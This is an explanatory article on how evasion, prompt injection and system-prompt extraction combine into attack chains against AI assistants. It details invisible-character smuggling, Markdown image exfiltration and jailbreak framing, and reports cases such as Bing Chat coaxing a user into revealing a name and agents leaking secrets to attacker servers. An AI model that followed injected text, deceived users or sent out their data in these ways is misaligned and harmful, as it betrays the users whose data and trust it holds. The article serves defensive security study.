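# Attack chains against AI assistants: how evasion, injection and extraction combine

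## How an AI assistant handles instructions and data

An AI assistant is an application built around a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. The application connects the model to a user's data, such as a mailbox or a folder of documents, and often to tools, which are other programs that search the web, send messages or edit files. Examples include Microsoft 365 Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT. An assistant that takes several actions by itself is called an agent.

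An attack chain against an AI assistant combines several weaknesses, each often minor alone, into one compromise. Typically, an attacker's text gets past a filter, the model follows the instructions in it, and the assistant then leaks private data or takes an unwanted action. What happens between a request and its answer helps explain why these weaknesses combine so well.

The developer builds the application and writes its standing instructions. The user signs in and makes requests. An outside attacker has no account but can write something that the assistant will later read. Prompt injection means getting the model to follow instructions that its developer or user did not intend. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), a review of thirty-six studies and incidents, divides it into two types. In direct injection, the user is the attacker and types the instructions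 in. In indirect injection, the user is the victim, because an outsider plants instructions in a web page, document or email that the assistant reads while working for the user. One planted page can reach every user whose assistant retrieves it.

### From request to answer

Suppose an employee asks her assistant to summarise her new email. The model first receives the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions about what the assistant is for and how it should behave. Only the developer and the company that supplies the model can write the system prompt. The employee's request comes after it.

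OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives every message a role, which the application sets and the model cannot change. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI's own rules have the highest authority, followed by the developer's instructions and then the user's. Tool output and quoted text have no authority by default, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information.

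The model has no copy of the mailbox, so the application has to fetch the messages. This is an example of retrieval-augmented generation, in which the application searches for material relevant to the request and adds it to the model's input, and the model answers from it. Microsoft calls supplying this material "grounding". According to Microsoft, when a user sends Copilot a prompt, it looks up her emails, chats and documents through a service named Microsoft Graph, then sends the model a prompt that can include text from them. Copilot reads only what the signed-in user has permission to read.

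That rule keeps one employee out of another's files, but it doesn't restrict who wrote the text an employee can read. She can read her own mail, and anyone who knows her address can write to it. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) calls a tool with access to email a perfect source of untrusted content, meaning text that an outsider could have written. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker who cannot query Copilot and only needs to email someone who uses it.

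Next the application assembles the context window, which is all the text the model receives at once: system prompt, request, retrieved messages, and any earlier turns of the conversation. In the simplest case this is plain string concatenation. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) puts it in a formula:

$$\mathcal{F}(p \,\|\, d)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the model, $p$ is the developer's prompt, $d$ is the data, and the double bar means that the application joins the two texts end to end. Joining them does not prevent whoever wrote $d$ from including instructions. The combined text contains writing from the developer, the user and every stranger with a message in the inbox.

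The model then produces its output, which may be the summary or a tool call. In OpenAI's scheme, the model calls a tool by generating a message addressed to it. The application runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation as a new message, and invokes the model again, repeating this until the model marks its turn as finished. If the assistant opens a web page mentioned in one of the emails, the page's text also enters the context window, so the page's owner can add text that the model reads. Tools commonly act on behalf of the signed-in user, and Microsoft (2025) lists "performing unintended actions using the user's credentials" among the possible results of indirect injection. An attacker's text can therefore trigger actions that use the victim's permissions. Some of these actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, are hard or impossible to undo.

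Several well-known attacks got data out through the step that displays the assistant's answer on the screen. Many assistants write in Markdown, a plain-text notation that uses punctuation marks to indicate headings, hyperlinks and images, and the application converts it into a formatted page. A user has to click a hyperlink to open it, but the browser usually requests an image from its address as soon as the answer appears. An address can carry extra text, so if the model writes private data into an image's address, whoever runs the server at that address receives the data with the request. Willison calls this Markdown exfiltration, where exfiltration means moving data to a place the attacker can read. The model doesn't need a tool for sending data, because the user's browser sends it.

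Browsers can limit this with a content security policy, a list supplied by the application of the sites from which a page may load images and other material. The browser blocks requests to any other site. It checks only which site a request goes to, not what else the address contains. The protection therefore fails if a listed site can forward the request to somebody else, as happened in EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw disclosed in June 2025.

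Finally, some of the exchange remains after the answer. Copilot stores prompts and responses in a chat history, which the user can review and delete. An application with long-term memory also saves facts or preferences from one session and places them in the context window of later ones. These entries nominally belong to the user, but where the model writes them, anything else in its context window can influence them, so an outsider whose text has steered the model may in effect write an entry. Brodt and colleagues class the poisoning of memory and of retrieved material as persistence, meaning that the attacker's instructions survive beyond the session in which they arrived. Retrieval can produce a weaker form of persistence without any memory feature, since a malicious email stays in the mailbox until someone deletes it and a later search may bring it up again.

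### One sequence of tokens

All of this would matter much less if the model could reliably distinguish who wrote each part of its input. Software splits the text into tokens, units the size of a word or part of a word, and the model receives them as one sequence. Developers add special markers to show where each message begins and which role it has, and training teaches the model to give some roles more weight than others. However, the model only learns to follow these markers, and no separate mechanism enforces them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters and role labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

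Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much the labels affect the way a model internally represents the role of a text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers of five different roles, then trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could only learn the effect of the markers. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening. The classifier gave the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning when it was correctly marked, and 83% when all markers were removed. When they marked the whole conversation as user text, the reasoning passages still scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text, which shows that style had outweighed the label.

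That case study used one small open model, but other models showed the same pattern when user-style text appeared inside tool markers. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This correlation could have other causes, but a separate test on harmful requests makes a causal reading fairly plausible. In that test, rewording the injected text to keep its argument but remove its imitated style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

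Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, give more weight to the role markers. An outsider can type a marker's characters into a document, but the software that cuts text into tokens, which runs on the developer's server, determines whether the model receives them as a genuine marker or as ordinary text. Zhan and colleagues kept the characters fixed, changed only this encoding, and counted how often an agent called a tool the attacker had named. Encoding the forged markers as ordinary text lowered the attack's success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of four families of open-weight models. On the fourth, the rate fell by only 8 points because the model still treated the forged text as a turn based on its wording.

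These results are compatible because both markers and style give text authority, and an attacker can try to imitate either. Developers can largely prevent attackers from imitating markers by encoding untrusted text properly. They have no comparable way to remove everything that sounds like a request from a stranger's email, because ordinary emails often contain requests.

The model should not ignore every instruction in the data. OpenAI's document gives the example of a coding assistant, which a user expects to act on the notes that programmers leave in a project's files. The user has implicitly given those files some authority. The model must then work out which instructions belong to the task, and OpenAI asks it to use "context, common sense, and careful judgment". This is reasonable guidance for a model, but a very weak rule for controlling access.

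It is unclear whether the problem can be removed altogether. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating the two. Careful prompting and extra training did not produce reliable separation in a model that remained useful. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), a preprint, claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible where instructions and data pass through the same embedding, the step that turns each token into a list of numbers, and nothing enforces a separation between them. Even if the proof holds, it rules out only perfect prevention under those conditions, and leaves open how rare successful attacks can become and what a developer can do outside the model.

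### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison coined the term prompt injection in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language applications use to query a database. A careless application builds its query by inserting a visitor's input directly into a command. If the input contains the punctuation that ends a value, the database treats the rest of the input as part of the command and may reveal or alter records it should have protected. This happens for the reason described above. The application joined trusted and untrusted text, and the database could not tell them apart.

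Parameterised queries are an exact remedy for SQL injection. The application sends the database a command with placeholders and supplies the values separately. The database fixes the structure of the command before it processes the values, so it treats them as data whatever characters they contain. This works because a database engine separates instructions from data.

David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that the analogy fails here. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. The attack resembles SQL injection, but a language model has no placeholders reserved for data and only predicts the next token. Filters, special training and the marking of data impose a distinction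 between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks. He worries that security staff who know SQL injection will expect a similar fix and build systems that are safe only if one exists.

He proposes a different comparison, with the "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so developers should limit what a deceived model can do and should not use one where the remaining risk is intolerable. He cites a simple rule that a model reading a party's text should hold no more privileges than that party. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no more access to the company's files than the stranger has.

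Brodt and colleagues object to the analogy for other reasons. SQL injection mostly affects the database, whereas prompt injection can affect anything the application has permission to access. Prompt injection can also arrive in an image or a sound recording as well as in text, and the same input does not always produce the same result.

The centre's claim that a model makes no distinction at all is slightly too strong for models trained on roles, given how much the markers mattered in the experiments of Zhan and colleagues. The argument needs only the weaker claim that the model makes the distinction unreliably and nothing enforces it. The comparison with SQL therefore describes the cause well but is misleading about the fix. David C himself forecasts only "a good chance" that no equivalent fix will come.

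### The usual safeguards

Without such a cure, developers place safeguards at several points along the path from request to answer:

- An input filter, often a second model trained to recognise injections, examines untrusted content before the assistant's model acts on it.
- Trained refusal is the model's own learned tendency to decline harmful requests and to disregard instructions found in data; Google trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of attacks for this purpose.
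- An output filter removes dangerous elements from the answer, as Gemini's does when it stops images with outside addresses from appearing, according to The Hacker News (2025).
- A network restriction, such as a content security policy, limits where the application or the browser can send requests.
- User confirmation makes the assistant ask before a risky action.

The first two are probabilistic. They make an attack less likely to succeed, but a new wording may get through. A network restriction is deterministic because it applies the same rule whatever the model has written, although the rule may have a gap. Microsoft advises designers to combine both kinds and expect some attacks to succeed, and it describes checking risky actions with the user as the last line of defence. That check depends on the developer recognising the action as risky. An assistant that asks before sending an email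 will not normally ask before displaying a summary, even though loading an image in the summary can also send data out.

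## Evasion, injection and extraction: what each weakness is

Evasion, prompt injection and extraction each break a different rule. Evasion means shaping an input or output so that a safeguard fails to stop content it is meant to stop. Prompt injection breaks the rule that only the developer and the user should direct the model, each within their own authority. Extraction means obtaining information that the assistant should keep from the person obtaining it.

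Evasion lets an attacker get content to a place it should not reach, injection lets them influence what the model does, and extraction lets them obtain information. Evasion is worth little alone, because getting a message past a filter achieves nothing if the message then has no effect.

Evasion and extraction have older meanings in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on trained models. In that field, evasion usually means altering an input so that a classifier mislabels it, for example by changing a few pixels in a photograph. Evasion against an assistant includes this kind of attack, because many input filters are classifiers. Model extraction means building a copy of a model from its answers to many queries, whereas extraction from an assistant targets the text that the model has read.

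### Evasion

An attacker may have to get past a human reader, an input filter, the model's refusals or an output filter, and a trick that works on one can be useless against another.

The simplest way to hide text from a person is to give it a colour that nearly matches the background, a technique Brodt and colleagues describe for hiding instructions in a document. The reader sees blank space, but the words are still in the file and the application passes them to the model.

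Invisible characters do the same in plain text. Unicode, the standard that assigns each character a number, includes many characters that display nothing. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) credits Boucher and colleagues with a systematic account of such attacks in 2022, which also covered look-alike letters and characters that reorder or delete text. Unicode's deprecated Tags block duplicates English letters, digits and punctuation in a form that virtually no font shows. Security researchers have documented since 2024 that several leading models read these characters as normal text and follow instructions written in them. The technique is called ASCII smuggling, after researcher Johann Rehberger's tool ASCII Smuggler.

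Hiding an instruction from people helps the attacker only if the model can still read it. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tests this with two encodings. One uses the Tags block, which has one invisible character for each visible one. The other writes each character as eight binary digits, with one invisible character for zero and another for one, so a 12-character instruction becomes 96 characters long. The models receive no hint, a hint that hidden characters are present, the full decoding rules, or the full rules plus an instruction worded as an attack. The condition without hints is the closest to reading a stranger's email, because a developer would have no reason to put decoding rules for hidden text in the system prompt. An attacker could include the rules in the email, but the recipient might notice them.

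Whether a character is invisible also depends on the program that displays it. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a data file. Of these, 130 were invisible and did not change the layout, though some may still appear in other browsers or editors. A message that looks clean to its recipient could therefore look odd to an administrator who opens it in a different program.

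An attacker evades an input filter by changing the form of the text while keeping a meaning that the model can recover. The attacker can simply reword the text. Brodt and colleagues also list Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, and ASCII art, which draws letters out of punctuation marks. These disguises exploit a difference in ability between the filter and the larger model behind it. For example, the model may easily decode a Base64 string that the filter cannot.

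Too much disguise can also stop the model from following the request. In *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, Gakh and Bahsi (2025) tested "leet" spelling, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits and symbols. They had to choose one substitution for each letter by hand before the model would reliably act on the disguised requests.

Jailbreaking means getting past the model's own refusals. In 2023, the computer scientist Alexander Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why it works. The first is competing objectives. Training rewards the model for being both helpful and safe, so an attacker can frame a request to make refusal seem unhelpful. The second is mismatched generalisation, meaning that the model learned to handle many more languages and formats than its safety training covered. A request it would refuse in plain English may therefore succeed in an unusual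 format.

Early jailbreaks told the model to disregard its rules. Later ones gave it a fictional character to play, spread the request over several turns, or added strings of characters found by an optimisation procedure. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) adds invisible characters to a harmful question to stop the model from refusing it. The question looks the same on screen, but the model receives a different sequence of tokens.

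An output filter examines the model's answer, so the attacker gets the model to disguise what it writes. One such filter checks each answer for a canary word, a random word that the developer plants in the system prompt. Gakh and Bahsi found that the canary checks in two open-source detection tools, Vigil and Rebuff, were not effective against system prompt leaks, and proposed improvements. Even a well-built check for one exact word could miss an answer that respells the word or paraphrases the prompt.

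*Prompt injection*, a series of posts (Willison, 2025), describes an attack in which the disguise also fools a person. The injected text tells the assistant to encode private data in Base64, show the user a false error message, and ask her to paste the encoded text into a website to recover her work. The user then leaks the data herself without recognising it.

### Injection

Injection attacks can be classed as direct or indirect by how the instructions arrive, but an older division is by what the attacker wants. In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) took 35 prompts for small GPT-3 applications from OpenAI's examples page and inserted hostile instructions where the user's text belonged. They tested goal hijacking, where the attacker tries to make the model abandon its task and print a chosen string, and prompt leaking, where the attacker tries to make it print the developer's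 prompt. Their best attacks hijacked the goal in 58.6% of attempts and leaked the prompt in 23.6%.

Small changes in wording had a large effect on leaking, which succeeded in 2.9% of attempts when the injected text asked the model to print its prompt and 23.6% when it asked for a spell-check of the prompt. Injecting a harmless string succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 58.6% for hateful strings and 49.3% for violent ones. The models are long obsolete, but the last result still matters for assistants, because an attacker rarely needs the model to write anything offensive.

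Perez and Ribeiro compared five GPT-3 models and found that the most capable was the easiest to hijack, with an attack success rate of 58.6%, compared with 13.8% for the smallest. They take this as a sign that vulnerability may grow with capability. Five models from one family are weak evidence for such a trend, and vulnerability didn't rise consistently with capability among the models in between. A more modest reading is that a model that follows instructions better will, without other training, also follow an attacker's instructions better.

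Later surveys, such as *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), still list goal hijacking and prompt leaking as the two subtypes of direct injection. But prompt leaking belongs under both injection and extraction, because it uses injection to extract the prompt.

Injection doesn't require an attacker. Willison describes a demonstration chatbot that answered questions from his software's documentation. When someone asked it about the meaning of life, the search found nothing relevant and returned the closest match, some release notes containing a sample prompt that told a model to pretend to be a gerbil. The chatbot then answered as a gerbil. Nobody had disguised the prompt, and the chatbot revealed no private information.

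### Whether jailbreaking is a kind of injection

Researchers disagree about where jailbreaking ends and injection begins. *LLM in the Middle*, a systematic review by Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025), notes that the literature often uses the two terms interchangeably. According to the security company Pillar Security, the OWASP and MITRE attack catalogues both class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. This makes some sense, because in both cases someone manipulates a model by crafting its input.

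In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, Schulhoff (2024) describes giving up a similar view after a conversation on the social network X. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* recounts the exchange. Riley Goodside, who had publicised prompt injection before it had a name, presented an attack written in invisible text, and another participant questioned whether it was prompt injection. Willison's answer helped change Schulhoff's mind. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, also treats injection and jailbreaking as distinct and groups them under the broader term "prompt hacking". It defines injection as overriding a developer's instructions, while jailbreaking can happen where no developer has given any.

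In a March 2024 post, Willison wrote that an attack is prompt injection only if someone has combined trusted and untrusted text. Jailbreaking attacks a model's safety training, and in his view the usual damage is an embarrassing screenshot. Prompt injection attacks an application, so the damage depends on what the application can read and do.

He gives a practical reason for insisting on this. If a company buys an "injection detector" trained on jailbreaks, it may block a request for a napalm recipe disguised as a grandmother's bedtime story, yet pass an email asking the assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address. The email's request would be ordinary if it came from the user. It is an attack only because a stranger wrote it, and it contains nothing that a detector of harmful content would flag.

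Other works distinguish injection from jailbreaking differently. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* distinguishes them by objective, with injection taking over the application's task and jailbreaking producing content that a policy forbids. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes them by disguise, since a jailbreak makes a harmful request look harmless, whereas an injection makes user input look like system instructions. Brodt and colleagues treat the two as successive steps, in which injection is complete once the attacker's text has entered the context window, and jailbreaking follows only if the model would otherwise refuse.

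This last definition is unusually broad, since most writers count an injection as successful only when the model follows it. The same experiment would produce a much higher success rate under Brodt and colleagues' definition, which also counts every email that the assistant retrieved and then ignored.

No definition removes the overlap entirely, as Willison concedes. Developers write many safety rules into the system prompt, such as ChatGPT's restrictions on image generation, and a user who overrides those rules has both jailbroken the assistant and injected instructions. The optimised strings that researchers developed for jailbreaking can also break defences against injection, particularly those that rely on another AI model to detect attacks.

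For analysing attack chains, it is still better to keep "jailbreak" and "injection" apart and treat a jailbreak as a form of evasion. A jailbreak gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, and some chains contain no such request. Someone who assumes that every injection includes a jailbreak will expect refusal training to stop those chains too.

### Extraction

The information may come from the model's training data, from the system prompt, or from the context window and memory. Models memorise some of their training text. Moia and colleagues point out that the memorised text can include personal information, access keys and, where a company has further trained the model on its own documents, proprietary data.

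Data in the context window or memory matters most in attack chains, because the context window can hold one particular person's current email and files. Training data, by contrast, is the same for everyone who uses a model, and an attacker cannot choose whose secrets it contains. A system prompt is also normally the same for every user of an application.

This data is also harder for an outsider to reach. An outsider can open an account, ask for the system prompt and read the answer on their own screen, but to get another person's email they have to inject instructions and then move the answer off the victim's screen. Extraction of this kind therefore nearly always depends on other steps.

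Researchers have studied system prompts more, partly because extraction is easy to test on commercial products. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023) describes an early example in which five handwritten requests extracted secret prompts in over 60% of cases on every model tested, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, automated the search for requests that work. Their attacker was itself a coding agent with 28 fixed strategies. Half of these need only one message, such as asking for a translation or claiming authority, and the other half unfold over a conversation. Before each attempt, the agent ranked the strategies by a standard formula:

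$$\mathrm{UCB}(s) = \bar{r}_s + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_s}}$$

Here $\bar{r}_s$ is the success rate of strategy $s$ so far, $n_s$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, $N$ is the total number of attempts, and $c$ is a constant. A strategy ranks highly if it has worked before or if the agent has hardly tried it. Zheng and colleagues report success within 20 attempts per model on all 41 commercial models they tested. The attack took an average of 4.8 turns on models available only through their developers' servers and 1.3 turns on versions modified by hobbyists.

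The 100% figure calls for some caution because Zheng and colleagues did not have the true prompts of most of these models and measured consistency instead. They compared the meaning of answers to the same strategy and to different strategies, and counted an average score of at least 0.7 as success. A model could also reach that score by inventing the same plausible prompt every time. In 26.8% of cases, the models named the wrong company as their developer, an error unlikely to appear in a genuine system prompt.

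Their case study of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is more convincing. Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.5, disclosed its 6,973-token system prompt in response to a simple request. Its subagents, the helpers it delegates tasks to, refused at first. Zheng and colleagues then told Claude Code to try extraction strategies on the subagents, and it got them to disclose their prompts too. For one subagent, the researchers could compare the extracted prompt with one that others had recovered from the published software, and the two scored 0.94 for similarity of meaning.

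They also ran a controlled test on four leading models whose prompts they knew. Adding an instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered extraction quality by only 6.0%, while describing known attack types in the prompt lowered it by 18.4%.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, tested an older extraction attack on 150 prompts, the simplest about 100 tokens long and the most complex over 4,000. The attack did worse as the prompts became longer and more structured. It also did worse when the application showed only the final answer and hid the model's reasoning and tool calls. Their own method, ExtraHerO, starts with a template of the parts that system prompts usually have, then recovers one part at a time, using what it has found to phrase the next request. It did better than earlier methods on GPT-4o and on six agents that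 operate phones, browsers or computers.

They also show that similarity scores can be very misleading. In their example, the true prompt tells an agent to access the user's calendar and summarise upcoming events. A reconstruction that tells the agent to refuse to do so scores 84 out of 100 on a common measure of shared wording, while a correct paraphrase scores 27. Zheng and colleagues compared meaning as well as wording, which helps, but a high average score can still hide a missing or reversed rule, and that rule may be the part that matters to an attacker.

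### What a leaked system prompt gives an attacker

A system prompt often lists the assistant's tools, the format of each tool call, which actions need the user's approval, and the exceptions to its safety rules. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a model that may answer in detail once someone has established an educational context. An attacker who has read that rule can write a request that meets its condition with much less trial and error. If the prompt says that the assistant may share documents with colleagues without asking, the attacker knows to pose as a colleague. The prompt also shows the developer's writing style, and the experiments on role confusion found that injected text can gain some of the authority of a more trusted role by imitating that role's style.

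Li and colleagues measure this benefit directly. They define the "adversarial utility" of an extracted prompt $\theta'$ as the change it makes to the success rate of a later attack, such as an indirect injection:

$$\mathrm{Utility}(\theta') = \mathrm{ASR}_{\theta'} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{w/o}}$$

The first term is the success rate when the attacker has the extracted prompt, and the second is the rate without it. On this measure, ExtraHerO improved on earlier extraction methods by an average of 30.5% on agents and 6.0% on chatbots. These figures compare extraction methods and don't measure how often the later attack succeeded. The larger gain on agents makes sense, since an agent's prompt contains more information about tools and procedures.

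The system prompt is normally the same for every user, so an attacker can extract it from their own account, give it to a similar model, and refine the injection there until it works, all before contacting the victim. A leak isn't essential, since anyone can learn a good deal about an assistant by using it. Telling the assistant to keep its prompt secret offers so little protection that developers should write system prompts assuming attackers will read them.

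### Four cases

A user who talks a chatbot into explaining something it was trained to refuse has evaded the refusal. If the model has no developer's prompt to override, this is not injection by Willison's test, and if the explanation is generally available, the user has not extracted anything confidential.

Next, an outsider sends a calendar invitation whose description asks the assistant to add another meeting, and the assistant does so when the user asks about her week. This is indirect injection without evasion. The text is in plain view, and the assistant often adds meetings. Brodt and colleagues point out that a request the model would normally carry out needs no jailbreak. Evasion means shaping text to get past a check, so this example doesn't count as evasion even if training should have taught the model to ignore instructions in an invitation. That training failed against an ordinary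 sentence.

A user who asks an assistant for its system prompt and receives it has extracted information. Claude Code, for example, revealed its prompt in response to a simple request that involved no disguise and no conflict with an instruction to keep the prompt secret. In *What is a prompt injection attack?*, Kosinski and Forrest recount a case that combined extraction with direct injection, in which the Stanford student Kevin Liu obtained the instructions of Microsoft's Bing Chat by telling it to disregard them and then asking what they were.

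An attacker sends an employee an email containing an instruction in invisible characters, worded to get past the input filter. When she asks the assistant to summarize her inbox, it follows the instruction. The disguise is the evasion, since it gets the message past both the employee and the filter, and the instruction itself is the injection. If the instruction is to reveal the contents of a private file, extraction follows, but it could equally be to delete something. The employee or the filter might have stopped the message if it had not been disguised, and the hidden text would have had no effect if the assistant had not followed it.

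## What turns separate weaknesses into an attack chain

Weaknesses form an attack chain when exploiting one creates a condition that a later step needs and that would not otherwise hold. In the example of the email with an invisible instruction, the model can follow the instruction only if the disguise gets it past the filter, and the model fetches the private file only if it follows the instruction.

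Security researchers described attacks on computer networks as chains long before AI assistants existed. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* describes sequences in which each exploit can use the access that earlier ones gained, and the last one achieves the attacker's goal. MITRE's *Chains and Composites*, part of a public catalogue of software weaknesses, similarly defines a chain as a sequence in which one weakness creates the conditions for another. In its example, a program miscalculates how much memory it needs because the number is too large to store, so it reserves too little and later writes past the end of the reserved space.

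An attacker who sends fifty differently worded emails until one gets past the filter has completed only one step, because the successful email did not depend on the other forty-nine. A leaked system prompt is a borderline case. It is part of the chain only if the later injection depends on a detail in it that the attacker could not have found another way.

A gradual jailbreak over several turns is harder to classify, but it is more useful to count the whole conversation as one step than as a chain. Although the last request might fail without the earlier messages, all the turns target the same safeguard, the model's refusal, and the attacker usually gains little until the model complies.

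Two flaws in the same product form a chain only if one helps an attacker exploit the other. An assistant might reveal its system prompt to anyone who asks and also add meetings on a stranger's instructions. If neither flaw helps with the other, fixing one leaves the other just as dangerous, whereas fixing a necessary step in a chain stops everything that depends on it.

### A simple chain: Bing Chat in 2023

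Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant. Users of the Edge browser could open Bing Chat in a sidebar and let it read the page they were viewing. In one demonstration, the attacker wanted the user's real name, which a government might use to identify a journalist or whistle-blower. The attack had four steps:

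1. The attacker puts instructions in a part of a web page that the browser does not display. When the user opens the page and chats in the sidebar, the instructions enter the context window.
2. The model follows them and tries to get the user to reveal their name.
3. The user gives the name, which adds it to the context window.
4. The model writes the name into a hyperlink's address and persuades the user to click, which carries the name to the attacker's website.

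In one test session, the researchers played the user and asked about the weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about their plans and their work. When they claimed to be a journalist, it asked whether they used a pen name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to an exclusive website, with an access code supposedly generated from the name. The injected text contained instructions to persuade the user without raising suspicion, but did not suggest any topics or techniques.

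At the time, Bing Chat ended the session if a user typed a jailbreak prompt, but it did not apply the same check to text from a web page, so the attacker didn't need to disguise the text placed there.

This demonstrated that the steps could work together. Greshake and colleagues tested the attack on pages stored on their own computer, to avoid exposing other users, and reported the problem to OpenAI and Microsoft. They did not measure a success rate, though they say their prompts often worked on the first attempt. Because they also played the victim, the test gives little evidence of how often a real user would give a name and click the link. The attack depended on the user doing both, so it was not zero-click.

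### The lethal trifecta

Willison proposed a simple test for whether an assistant is exposed to data theft. He calls the combination of three capabilities the "lethal trifecta":

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

Private data gives the attacker something to steal, untrusted content gives them a way to instruct the model, and external communication gives them a way to get the data out. Willison counts any tool as external communication if it can make a web request, load an image or offer the user a hyperlink. His argument also depends on a fourth premise, that the model can't reliably tell whose instructions it is reading. If it could, an assistant could have all three capabilities and still ignore the attacker.

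In MITRE's terms, the trifecta is a composite, a set of weaknesses that creates a vulnerability only when all of them are present. Removing any one of them makes the composite unexploitable. The trifecta describes an assistant before anyone attacks it, whereas a chain describes the order in which an attacker uses the assistant's weaknesses. Willison lists attacks on more than a dozen products since April 2023 and says that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which stolen data could leave.

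Vendors cannot do this for a user who assembles the trifecta from separate tools. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to AI applications, encourages people to mix tools from different sources. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) gives an example with skills, add-ons that give an agent new abilities. An attacker posing as a business partner emailed a user and asked for a compilation of audit-related emails. The user then told the agent, "Help me check my emails, and handle what's needed." The agent used one skill to read the mailbox and another to send the material to the attacker, though neither skill was malicious.

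The three conditions may not be sufficient for theft, although some writers treat them as if they were. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) calls an agent that meets all three "unconditionally exploitable". An experiment in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this is too strong. The researchers gave an agent a tool for fetching web pages and a company knowledge base containing a secret, with no defences beyond the model's own training. They then had it summarise a blog post containing hidden instructions. The attack succeeded if the secret reached the researchers' server.

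They ran this test on many models, with the instructions reworded, translated or encoded. The attack succeeded in 72.4% of attempts on Grok 4, 28.3% on the larger of two Qwen3 models, 1.2% on GPT-4.1 nano and none on GPT-5 nano. All these agents met the three conditions, so the differences came mostly from the models' own behaviour. Model size did not reliably predict that behaviour. The larger Qwen3 model leaked more often than the smaller one (28.3% against 8.2%), but the larger of two Hermes 4 models leaked less often than the smaller one (0.1% against 6.0%).

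A result of zero doesn't establish that a model is safe, because Rall and colleagues tried each variant only once and used known techniques. They warn that repeated attempts could succeed more often. The three conditions make theft possible, but its likelihood depends on the model and the attacker's persistence. Willison's advice to avoid the combination still makes sense, because nobody can guarantee that the model will refuse every time.

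Whether all three conditions are necessary depends on who is attacking. Theft requires private data and a way for it to reach the thief, but neither has to be an obvious feature of the assistant. Bing Chat didn't have the user's name until it asked the user. In the attack that used a false error message to get the user to paste encoded text into a website, the user sent the data out herself, so blocking the assistant's web requests would not have stopped it.

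Untrusted content is necessary for an outsider who has no other influence over the model. Someone who has taken over an employee's account can simply type instructions. Someone who has tampered with the model's training may not need to send any instructions at all. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) analyses the case of a tampered model and gives five conditions for exfiltration, all of which must hold:

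$$S \wedge T \wedge A \wedge E \wedge R$$

Here $S$ is access to a secret, $T$ is the activation of a trigger for the malicious behaviour, $A$ is authority to propose or carry out an action, $E$ is a permitted path out, and $R$ is an adversary who can receive or decode the result. Authority is a useful addition to Willison's list because an assistant can have all three of his capabilities and still need the user's approval for each web request, which the attacker would also have to obtain. In the audit example, the user's vague request to handle whatever was needed may have led the agent to treat the transfer as authorised.

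### Harm without theft

An attacker may not need to steal private data to cause damage. *ASTELD* (2026) discusses a version of the trifecta in which the third condition includes acting on external services as well as communicating with them, and attributes this version to Microsoft's analysis of the agent OpenClaw. If an agent can take such actions, an injected instruction could make it install software or change a computer's settings. These harms require untrusted content and the ability to act. Access to private files might increase the damage but isn't required.

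Some attacks don't require a tool that can change anything. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to give false summaries of search results and to avoid using *The New York Times* as a source. In another injection, they instructed it to perform long background tasks before answering, and it often timed out without giving an answer. Unlike false summaries, which harm only users who believe them, the time-outs make the assistant useless to any user.

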